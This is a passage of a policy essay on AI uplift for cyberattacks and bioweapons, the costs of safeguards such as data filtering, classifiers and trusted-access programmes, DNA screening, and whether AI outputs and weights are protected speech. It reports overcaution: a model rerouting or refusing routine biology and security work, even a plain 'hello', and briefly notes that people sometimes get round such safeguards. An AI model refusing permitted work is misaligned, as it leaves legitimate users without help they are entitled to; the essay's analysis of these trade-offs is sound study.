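Uplift is easier to measure for cyberattacks because the work of an attack happens on a computer. A model that can break into a test system can probably break into a similar real one, and it can carry out the attack itself instead of explaining it to a beginner. Attacks are also common and usually kill nobody, so researchers can get evidence within months.

Anthropic's models have improved quickly at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored far higher in tests of this skill than the earlier Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Amodei. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published the same month, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real, about seven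 months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Restricted models did not keep that advantage for long. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells with safeguards, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its September system card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel forms of attack.

Real attacks have changed less dramatically. On 24 November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Anthropic said, in the report Ortutay covered, that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. The only misuse in that report that involved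 the Fable or Mythos models was one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

Much of what AI adds to cyberattacks seems to be more attempts by more people. A trial that measured only whether one person could break into one system would miss this. The timing and methods make AI a likely cause of the rise in attacks, but without a control group they don't prove it. According to the centre, the attackers mostly combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The "available anyway" objection is therefore stronger for ordinary hacking than for biology, where the need for practical skill is still an obstacle.

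### What would change people's minds

Supporters of restriction should become less confident if researchers repeated the laboratory trial with late-2026 models, with safeguards off and several hundred people in each group, and found that AI improved each step by no more than a few per cent. They could still argue that the next model might be different, but that would be a forecast. The trial should also include people with some scientific training, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, so a test of complete beginners may miss the people who matter most.

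Defenders of free access should change their position if the same trial showed a large improvement over a control group that had both the internet and the best open-weight models. That would answer the objection that the help is available anyway, at least until open-weight models caught up. If AI clearly beat the internet but not the open-weight models, defenders would have to accept that the danger was real, and supporters of restriction would have to accept that a rule for American chatbots could do little about it.

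A short list of forbidden instructions would leave officials little room for abuse, but it could remove most of the uplift only if that uplift came from a few specific instructions. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI helped most with growing ordinary human cells, which thousands of honest laboratories do every day and which no list of weapon instructions would include.

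## Do restrictions work, and what do they cost honest users?

A restriction broad enough to cover ordinary laboratory work will probably hinder honest scientists too. How much it hinders them depends on whether it applies to the training data, the answers or the users.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter by training several models from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

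The models then answered multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Anyone who always picked the longest answer on the original test would score 46%, when guessing at random should give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a harder version they never showed a model the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

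The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove, and the models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. This makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models.

To measure how well a filtered model can use information that someone gives it, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues think a model that can search the web would add little in such cases, because a person could do the same search. That seems too optimistic. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices without AI did badly even though they could search the whole internet, so a chatbot that found the right paper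 and explained it could help a great deal.

Filtering takes knowledge away from honest users, such as vaccine laboratories, as well as from attackers. For models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep the withheld papers in a separate library and let the model consult it only when working for a vetted user.

They also tried training models on false biology that Claude had written, hoping this would work better than leaving a gap in the models' knowledge. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Even if it had worked, the models would have taught the same false biology to students.

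A model with 6.9 billion parameters is tiny by the standards of late 2026. Experiments on small models can't rule out that a frontier model could infer some of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

### Grading the data by risk

Developers who want to filter data have to decide what to remove. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Jassi Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some frontier developers guess.

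Pannu co-authored *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Science*. The proposal would sort biological data into five levels by how much it could add to abilities such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus spread more easily. Governments, research funders and other organisations would control access to a narrow set of pathogen data, leave almost everything else open, and review the restrictions regularly. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should still get the data, but that nobody should be able to download it anonymously.

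Controls on particular datasets are much more precise than a word list, so they should not affect a history of the Soviet weapons programme or a university textbook. They would also bind developers of open-weight models, who can't train on data they can't get. But the controls work best for unpublished data. As Axios notes, if a dataset is still on the web, other people can take a finished model and train it on the data the developer left out.

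The obvious harm would be delays during an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post whose author admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine makers started work on it within days. They could not have waited weeks for a committee to decide which level the data belonged to. The proposal might well have left the genome itself open, but it is less clear which level would have applied to early measurements of how the virus spread between cells or animals. Any such system would need a fast exemption for emergencies and someone with the authority to use it.

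### Sending questions to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented large-scale attempt to restrict answers. When it launched in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over flagged requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with research that looks legitimate. It chose to release the model early and block too much rather than wait for more accurate classifiers.

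With the classifiers switched on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, and an outside tester found that it complied with none of the harmful single requests it received. People can sometimes get around safeguards like these, and Anthropic thinks preventing that completely is probably impossible.

Anthropic said the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dangerous users are presumably very rare. If one session in 100,000 came from somebody planning an attack, and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, they would interrupt about 5,000 honest sessions for each dangerous one. This might still be worthwhile, since the honest users get an answer from a fairly capable model and the attacker might have started an epidemic.

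The average also doesn't show which users are blocked. If one user in fifty were a biologist who got blocked in every session, and nobody else ever got blocked, the overall rate would be only 2%. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported a similar problem. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, he said Fable 5 switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello". He described the switch as silent, although Anthropic had said it would always tell users.

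The figures have improved since then but are hard to interpret. The drop in biology reroutings after Anthropic's August update came mostly from medical and educational questions. The company said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say what share of dangerous requests it missed. In September, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interruptions from its security safeguards per session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which the earlier safeguards had blocked. A company can reduce false alarms by blocking less, so a fall in interruptions doesn't by itself show that a classifier has become more accurate.

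The September announcement gives a more direct measure of how the safeguards affect ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about five percentage points, though some of the gap could be chance.

Professional biologists lose much more. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using the Fable models for professional biology or drug development, and tells people doing routine security work to expect frequent model switches. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests that produce no answer, including harmless questions from scientists, which it says is meant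 to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

Independent testers had trouble too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model, because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first it hid this from users. This drew criticism, including from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). A law that required companies to disclose every block might therefore cause more wrong refusals for a while. That is probably worth accepting, because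 people who don't know they have been refused can't complain and may rely on an answer that is worse than they think.

### Vetting the users

Trusted access could spare vaccine researchers most of these refusals. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching checks to risk, so that users of more dangerous tools have to show more about who they are and why they need the tools. It adds that controlled access lets the provider oversee how people use a tool. That oversight also gives the provider a record of users' research.

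The main harm to biologists so far has been delay. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join its access programme within weeks. By August it had enrolled its first participants, but it told scientists that month that everyone else in biology and chemistry would have to keep using its Opus models. In September it still expected to open general enrolment "soon", and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. This excluded public health laboratories in other countries, which may have equally good reasons to use it.

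Security programmes have gone further. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw, which a defender might need for checking a repair. The ordinary model refuses, but the version for vetted defenders writes it. Testing the flaw on a live system requires the third level, which OpenAI reserves for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's network.

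Anthropic restricts security work on its less powerful models as well. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separates activities with almost no honest use, such as writing ransomware, from those that defenders also need. Vetted users can apply to have only the second group unblocked.

By November 2026 OpenAI had renamed its programme Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and people who are under 18 or in some regions can't join. The key is a sensible precaution, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same access. Appeals are a bigger problem, because OpenAI's support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. When a fault in its verification process led OpenAI to remove some people's access, it apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get back in.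 A private company may be entitled to run its programme this way, but if the law made such access necessary for a person's job, a refusal without reasons would be much harder to defend.

Restrictions also reduce privacy, even for people who never apply for special access. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time staff looked at the data, and not to train models on it. Some outside testers still refused to submit their private test questions. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers, and let eligible customers avoid retention until that system was ready. Large companies evidently had the bargaining power to change this. A small laboratory that doesn't qualify presumably still has to accept 30-day retention.

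### Project Glasswing

Restricting who can use a model can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

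Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired only 75 (about 14%). It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

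The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought something was wrong with the data, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic withholds them on the grounds that publishing a flaw before people have repaired it would help attackers. This is standard practice in the industry, but it means outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. The best evidence against Schneier's suspicion comes from reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, who checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real, but agreed that only 62.4% were serious.

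The head start lasted about two months, from early April until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards in June. That is long enough for a browser's large paid staff to fix many flaws, but perhaps not for two volunteers who maintain a program at weekends.

### When open-weight models catch up

A rule for closed models loses much of its effect once someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. O'Brien and colleagues cite research from 2024 that put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. The gap varies by subject, and for simple questions it may already be zero.

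In the invented epidemic example from the discussion of uplift, AI added 20,000 expected deaths a decade, or 2,000 a year. A rule that prevented half of them would save 1,000 people a year. If an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards came out after nine months, the rule would save a total of 750 people over the decade instead of 10,000.

That is a little too pessimistic, because closed models improve in the meantime. A rule might always withhold the newest nine months of progress, which could be the most dangerous, but it could no longer withhold what open models had already learned. The old restrictions would still burden honest users until somebody removed them, so a restriction should probably lapse when open models catch up, unless its supporters can show that it still stops something.

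A company can try to keep the gap open. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argues that a copy made this way could reach the public without safeguards. It also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product.

Governments could require domestic developers to filter the training data of open-weight models, where O'Brien and colleagues' method has its greatest advantage. But such a rule would not bind the Chinese developers who currently make the best open-weight models. So anyone who relies on restricting knowledge needs either an international agreement or a control that works whichever model an attacker uses.

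### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genome needs the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering that DNA.

Screening doesn't restrict information. A student can read a virus's genome and ask any chatbot about it, but can't order the dangerous parts without giving an explanation. Screening also works regardless of how an attacker learned what to do, as do the other physical controls that Jeremy Howard prefers to limits on AI. It would be hard for a bad government to use against critics, because the screening list contains viral sequences rather than opinions.

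Screening has been largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen orders and customers, and the group estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework telling researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every American DNA company to screen, so a company could still sell to a privately funded customer without screening. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

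Even a good law on screening DNA orders would leave gaps. Companies in other countries might not screen, and a company that turns a customer away has no routine way to warn the others. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it. Screening does nothing to stop cyberattacks, and little to stop an attacker who already has a sample of a natural pathogen.

It burdens honest users much less than a chatbot classifier does. A false alarm delays one order from a customer who probably works in a laboratory and can explain what it is for. Hardly anyone else notices the system. But its benefits are no better measured than a classifier's, because nobody knows how many attackers it has deterred. The case for it is mostly that it imposes little burden and covers a step that many attackers could not easily avoid.

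### Evidence that would justify the cost

Researchers could test a restriction on answers by extending the laboratory trials to three groups of novices. All three would have the internet and the best open-weight models. The second group would also have the public version of a frontier model, and the third would have the same model without its biology safeguards. If the third group did much better than the first while the second did not, the safeguards would be withholding real help. If all three did equally well, the safeguards would be inconveniencing users with no benefit. Both versions of the model already exist, so the trial would need no new technology.

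A second trial should give the two versions to vaccine researchers and security engineers doing their normal work, and measure how much longer the work takes with the safeguards on. Supporters of a restriction could then compare the time honest users lose with the help it denies to attackers. They would still have to guess how many attackers there are, but that would be the only large guess left.

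Companies could publish other useful evidence now. For classifiers, they could report the share of dangerous requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, measured on the same set of requests and broken down by profession. Outside experts should choose the set, since a company that writes its own test can make both numbers look good. For trusted access, companies could report how many people applied, how long they waited, which countries they came from and how many approved users later misused the model.

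All of this would need repeating, because a good enough open-weight model might come out within months and provide the help that a restriction had been withholding.

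## Are AI answers and model weights protected speech?

An American court might strike down a restriction even if trials showed that it saved lives. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges have applied it to leaflets, films, video games and some computer code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it covers a chatbot's answers or the model weights that produce them, so lawyers argue mostly from older cases, several about people who published dangerous instructions.

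### Dangerous instructions before AI

American judges distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. When a state prosecutes a writer after publication, everyone can read the text and decide whether the prosecution is fair, but hardly anyone can do so when a judge bans the text beforehand. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to justify a ban, publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

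In 1979 a trial judge, Robert Warren, found one article dangerous enough to ban. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the secret together from public sources and interviews, much as people fear a chatbot might do with virology. His sources made no difference under the Atomic Energy Act. The law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a journalist who has never seen a government file. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help another country get one sooner.

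The ban lasted about six months. Then another newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule. According to Mark and Scher, no other court has directly addressed born secrets. They think the government would need hard evidence to defend a similar scheme for AI research. In 1979 it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs, but as of September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

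Courts have been more willing to hold people responsible for instructions after publication. In 1993 a hired killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual sold by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. Normally a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if they mean to provoke it immediately and are likely to succeed. The court reasoned that this rule protects arguments for breaking the law but not detailed help with breaking it, a distinction close to Scanlon's between reasons and means. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, and the court suggested that a publisher without that intent would usually be safe. Paladin later settled and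 stopped selling the manual.

Congress wrote a similar intent requirement into a criminal law in 1999. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) sets a prison sentence of up to 20 years for teaching others to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, or for distributing information about how to do it. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended someone to use the information for a violent federal crime, or knew that the recipient planned to.

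Prosecutors seem to use this law rarely. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that carried bomb instructions, got a year in prison in 2003. Jarrett Smith, a soldier, got 30 months in 2020 after giving bomb instructions to an undercover FBI agent. The prosecution of Rod Coronado, an environmental activist, is more troubling. After he gave a talk in San Diego in 2003, someone in the audience asked how he had made a fire bomb for an earlier arson, and he explained. A jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty. The intent requirement gave Coronado a defense to argue in court, but it didn't stop prosecutors from charging a political activist for answering a question.

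Neither *Rice* nor the 1999 law fits a chatbot well. A company that trains its model to refuse weapon questions doesn't intend to help attackers, and it usually knows nothing about the user's plans. Emailing a virus recipe to a known terrorist is already a crime, but a company probably doesn't commit one when its chatbot gives the same recipe to a stranger. A new law covering the company would be harder to defend than the old ones because it couldn't require intent.

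The other precedent concerns encryption programs, which the State Department treated as weapons in the 1990s and required a licence to export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked permission to publish a program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, and the department refused both. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for him, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It expressly left open whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

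The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish before the court could rule. The best-known precedent for the slogan "code is speech" therefore has no legal force. Other courts have followed its reasoning but have not always reached the same result. In 2001, one agreed that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

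### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

If a chatbot's answer counts as speech, a ban on certain answers is "content-based" because it depends on what the answer is about. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws. The government must show a compelling reason for the law and that it is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary and also covers other speech that does the same harm. Most laws fail this test. Courts apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules that limit speech only as a side effect, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night. The government then needs an important reason and a rule that reasonably fits it, but the rule doesn't have to be the one that restricts the least speech.

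Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects ordinary First Amendment rules, including strict scrutiny, to apply to AI. In a 2023 essay with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, he had suggested that AI answers are often the speech of the company behind the model. In the 2024 article, he puts more weight on the people who read the answers. A government can't ban Aristotle's works, even though dead authors have no constitutional rights, because living people may want to read them. The Supreme Court has protected advertising and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of their audiences. People also use chatbots to research and draft their own speech, so Volokh compares chatbots to the cameras people use to film the police. Several courts have protected that filming.

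Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the same argument about readers more forcefully. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to receive propaganda such as *Peking Review*, they also have a right to receive an answer from a chatbot. A government might reply that it is regulating a product, like a car or a toaster. Barthold answers that a book is a product too, and that nobody would let safety inspectors decide its contents.

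Barthold also argues that AI companies exercise editorial control, as newspapers do. In early 2024 Google's image generator drew Asian Vikings and Black Nazis, and people blamed Google, which promptly changed the generator. Barthold takes this as a sign that everyone understood the pictures as expressing Google's choices. This argument protects companies more than users, because if a refusal is an editorial choice, a biologist whose question is blocked has no constitutional complaint against the company.

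Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no one with constitutional rights is speaking when a chatbot answers. The company did not write the model's weights line by line and can't predict its outputs. A video game designer tries to tell a particular story, but an AI company wants a model that can produce almost any statement, including ones its staff have never thought about or would reject. The user isn't speaking either, because people ask questions to get something they didn't already have in mind. The model has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive only from those of the people in it.

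Salib would still give AI answers some First Amendment protection, of the kind given to listening and to tools that help people speak, such as theatres and radio waves. Courts would then usually apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, says this matters because he thinks effective safety laws have to step in well before a catastrophe and cover a wide range of answers. He thinks narrowing a law to survive strict scrutiny would make it protect people less.

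He is more convincing about speakers than about listeners. It does seem odd to call an answer about rootworms the opinion of an engineer who has never heard of them. But Volokh and Barthold can concede that point and argue from the reader's rights alone, and the 1965 case counts against the view that those rights are always weak. The Court struck that law down without considering whether the Chinese publisher had any rights. *Peking Review* was political propaganda, however. The other cases Barthold relies on range more widely, from religious leaflets to pornographic films and advertisements for drug prices, but none concerned instructions for doing harm, so they don't show that a reader has an equally strong right to a protocol for growing a dangerous virus.

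Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, took a position between these two at a congressional panel in September 2026. She thought some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the view that none of it is (NetCaucus, 2026, transcript). She thought the greatest danger came from officials who want to control which viewpoints people encounter. Barthold, who also spoke there, had by then joined NetChoice, an association of internet companies that often challenges technology laws in court.

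### Whether a file of numbers can be speech

Model weights are harder to think of as speech because nobody can read them. Rozenshtein compares a few lines of source code, which any programmer can follow, with the weights of a toy model, which even an expert can't interpret. He thinks weights are like object code because they are instructions for a machine. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain one. If that made the padlock speech, robbing a bank would be speech too, since it teaches people how to rob a bank.

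Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI at all. A government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. But he notes that most people use models on a company's servers and never need the weights. That won't reassure a researcher who needs to alter a model, or someone who doesn't want a company to keep a record of their questions.

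In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied this reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model could help cause mass casualties, or to take precautions that an open-weight developer probably couldn't. They argued that the bill restricted weights because of what the weights do, not what they express. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may impose even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

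A month later, Paradis (2024) argued the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. In Paradis's view, a language model is made out of human speech, and people decide which speech goes into it. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. People can't read a model's weights directly, but they can't read the data on a CD without a machine either, and a government can't ban the music for that reason. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

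The comparison is imperfect because a CD plays back the songs put on it, while a model can give a working answer that no document contained. Paradis grants that models transform their data far more than a CD does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter. He also limits his argument to language. A model trained on protein structures would have only the protection given to scientific data, so specialised biology models such as Evo 2, which process genomes instead of sentences, seem to fall outside his argument.

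Mark and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that train and run a model, but not its weights, because engineers write and discuss the algorithms. Paradis thinks the weights are speech and the algorithms are instructions, which get less protection. When lawyers disagree this completely, a legislator can't safely rely on either view. Mark and Scher also read *Bernstein* as deciding that object code is not speech. Rozenshtein reports that the court did not decide this, so their argument about weights has less support than it appears to.

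Mark and Scher's practical advice doesn't depend on this point. They tell lawmakers to assume a high level of protection and to write licensing rules that could survive it. A licence for releasing a model would be a prior restraint, but courts accept some licences if the law sets clear standards and includes safeguards such as quick decisions and review by a judge. If officials test how a model behaves, such as whether it tries to gain power, a court may treat the rule as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. If they test whether it will write instructions for a weapon, the rule probably depends on content and has to pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it still could if it states precisely which information counts as high-risk. A moratorium would be the hardest to defend.

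A licensing rule also needs a clear basis in a law passed by Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to have explicit authority from Congress before it settles a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question, and they don't think the Defense Production Act provides that authority. Congress wrote that law to ensure the government can get supplies, not to keep software away from the public.

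### What courts have said so far

The most discussed ruling came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights in court. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she criticized the company for comparing chatbots to video games without explaining how they are alike. She also let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed.

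People on both sides make too much of this ruling. Conway refused to dismiss the case at an early stage and left open whether AI answers are protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis cursory, and an article from AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that a final ruling along those lines would discourage people from developing AI tools.

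Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Barthold objects that Barrett was only asking, and that judges in at least two other cases in 2025 also treated her question as an answer. But Volokh points out that three more justices raised similar doubts in the same case. That makes four of the nine, so a company probably shouldn't count on an easy win in the Supreme Court.

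Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling, reports a more recent decision about social media companies. In August 2026, it says, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking content but not recommending it. If judges applied the same distinction to chatbots, a company's refusals might have more protection than its answers, to the disadvantage of users who want those answers.

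The case closest to *Rice* concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had asked the court to throw out the suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. *Rice* helps her to the extent that ChatGPT gave practical help with a crime, but it also helps OpenAI, because Paladin had admitted intent and OpenAI has not.

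Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accuse AI companies of arguing whatever suits them. In a suit over another teenager's suicide, OpenAI claimed First Amendment protection, but said in the same document that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. xAI told a Colorado court that every choice in building Grok was expressive, yet when Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update. Stanger and Schneier want companies to be liable for what their systems produce, unless a person adopts the output as their own. A Munich court moved toward such liability in May 2026, when it provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams.

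The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't settle the argument about speech. A newspaper has First Amendment rights and still has to pay if it libels someone. Volokh thinks AI companies should likewise have strong protection in general and be liable under the usual exceptions. Opportunistic arguments by a company's lawyers also don't take away the readers' rights that he and Barthold rely on.

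### A ban on expert help with biological weapons

Suppose Congress barred companies from letting a public chatbot give expert help with making a biological weapon. The ban would cover working instructions, advice on choosing a method, and explanations of why an attempt failed.

If Volokh and Barthold are right, a court would apply strict scrutiny. Hardly any judge would doubt that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, so the companies' lawyers would argue that the restriction is not narrowly tailored. They would point out that the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI in completing the core tasks, that open-weight models may answer the same questions, and that screening DNA orders restricts nobody's speech. The government would need newer and better evidence than the published trials provide.

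Mark and Scher think the government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A charity wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving conflicts to two groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on this, and did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States. That would help the government defend limits on AI, where its evidence of danger is partly a forecast. But the charity knew whom it was helping, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups. A ban on chatbot answers would mostly affect students and scientists with no connection to terrorism, so the comparison is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest.

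The penalty would also matter. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a case that Barthold relies on, the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law didn't require him to know what was in it. If booksellers were liable for every page, they would sell only what they had checked, and the public would have less to read. An AI company can't check every answer either. A law that punished every mistake would push it to refuse all virology questions, so a law that required reasonable safeguards would be easier to defend. The narrow ban would probably survive strict scrutiny if the government had good evidence, but this isn't certain. Even Salib, who wants to avoid strict scrutiny, accepts that some narrowly drawn rules might pass.

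On Salib's own reading, which calls for intermediate scrutiny, the ban would be much easier to defend. Preventing mass death is an important aim, and the law would not have to be the least restrictive one possible. But intermediate scrutiny also requires the government's purpose to be unrelated to suppressing expression, and a weapon recipe is dangerous because of what it tells the reader. The government argued for intermediate scrutiny in *Holder* too, and the Court applied a tougher test because what the charity wanted to say was the only reason the law applied to it. As a fallback, Salib and colleagues argue that courts have long let governments punish speech that is part of a crime. That would cover an answer to a terrorist but not one to an honest student, whose question isn't part of any crime.

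The two readings therefore probably lead to the same result for the narrow ban, but they differ more on broader rules. The predictions below are guesses, since no court has yet decided such a case.

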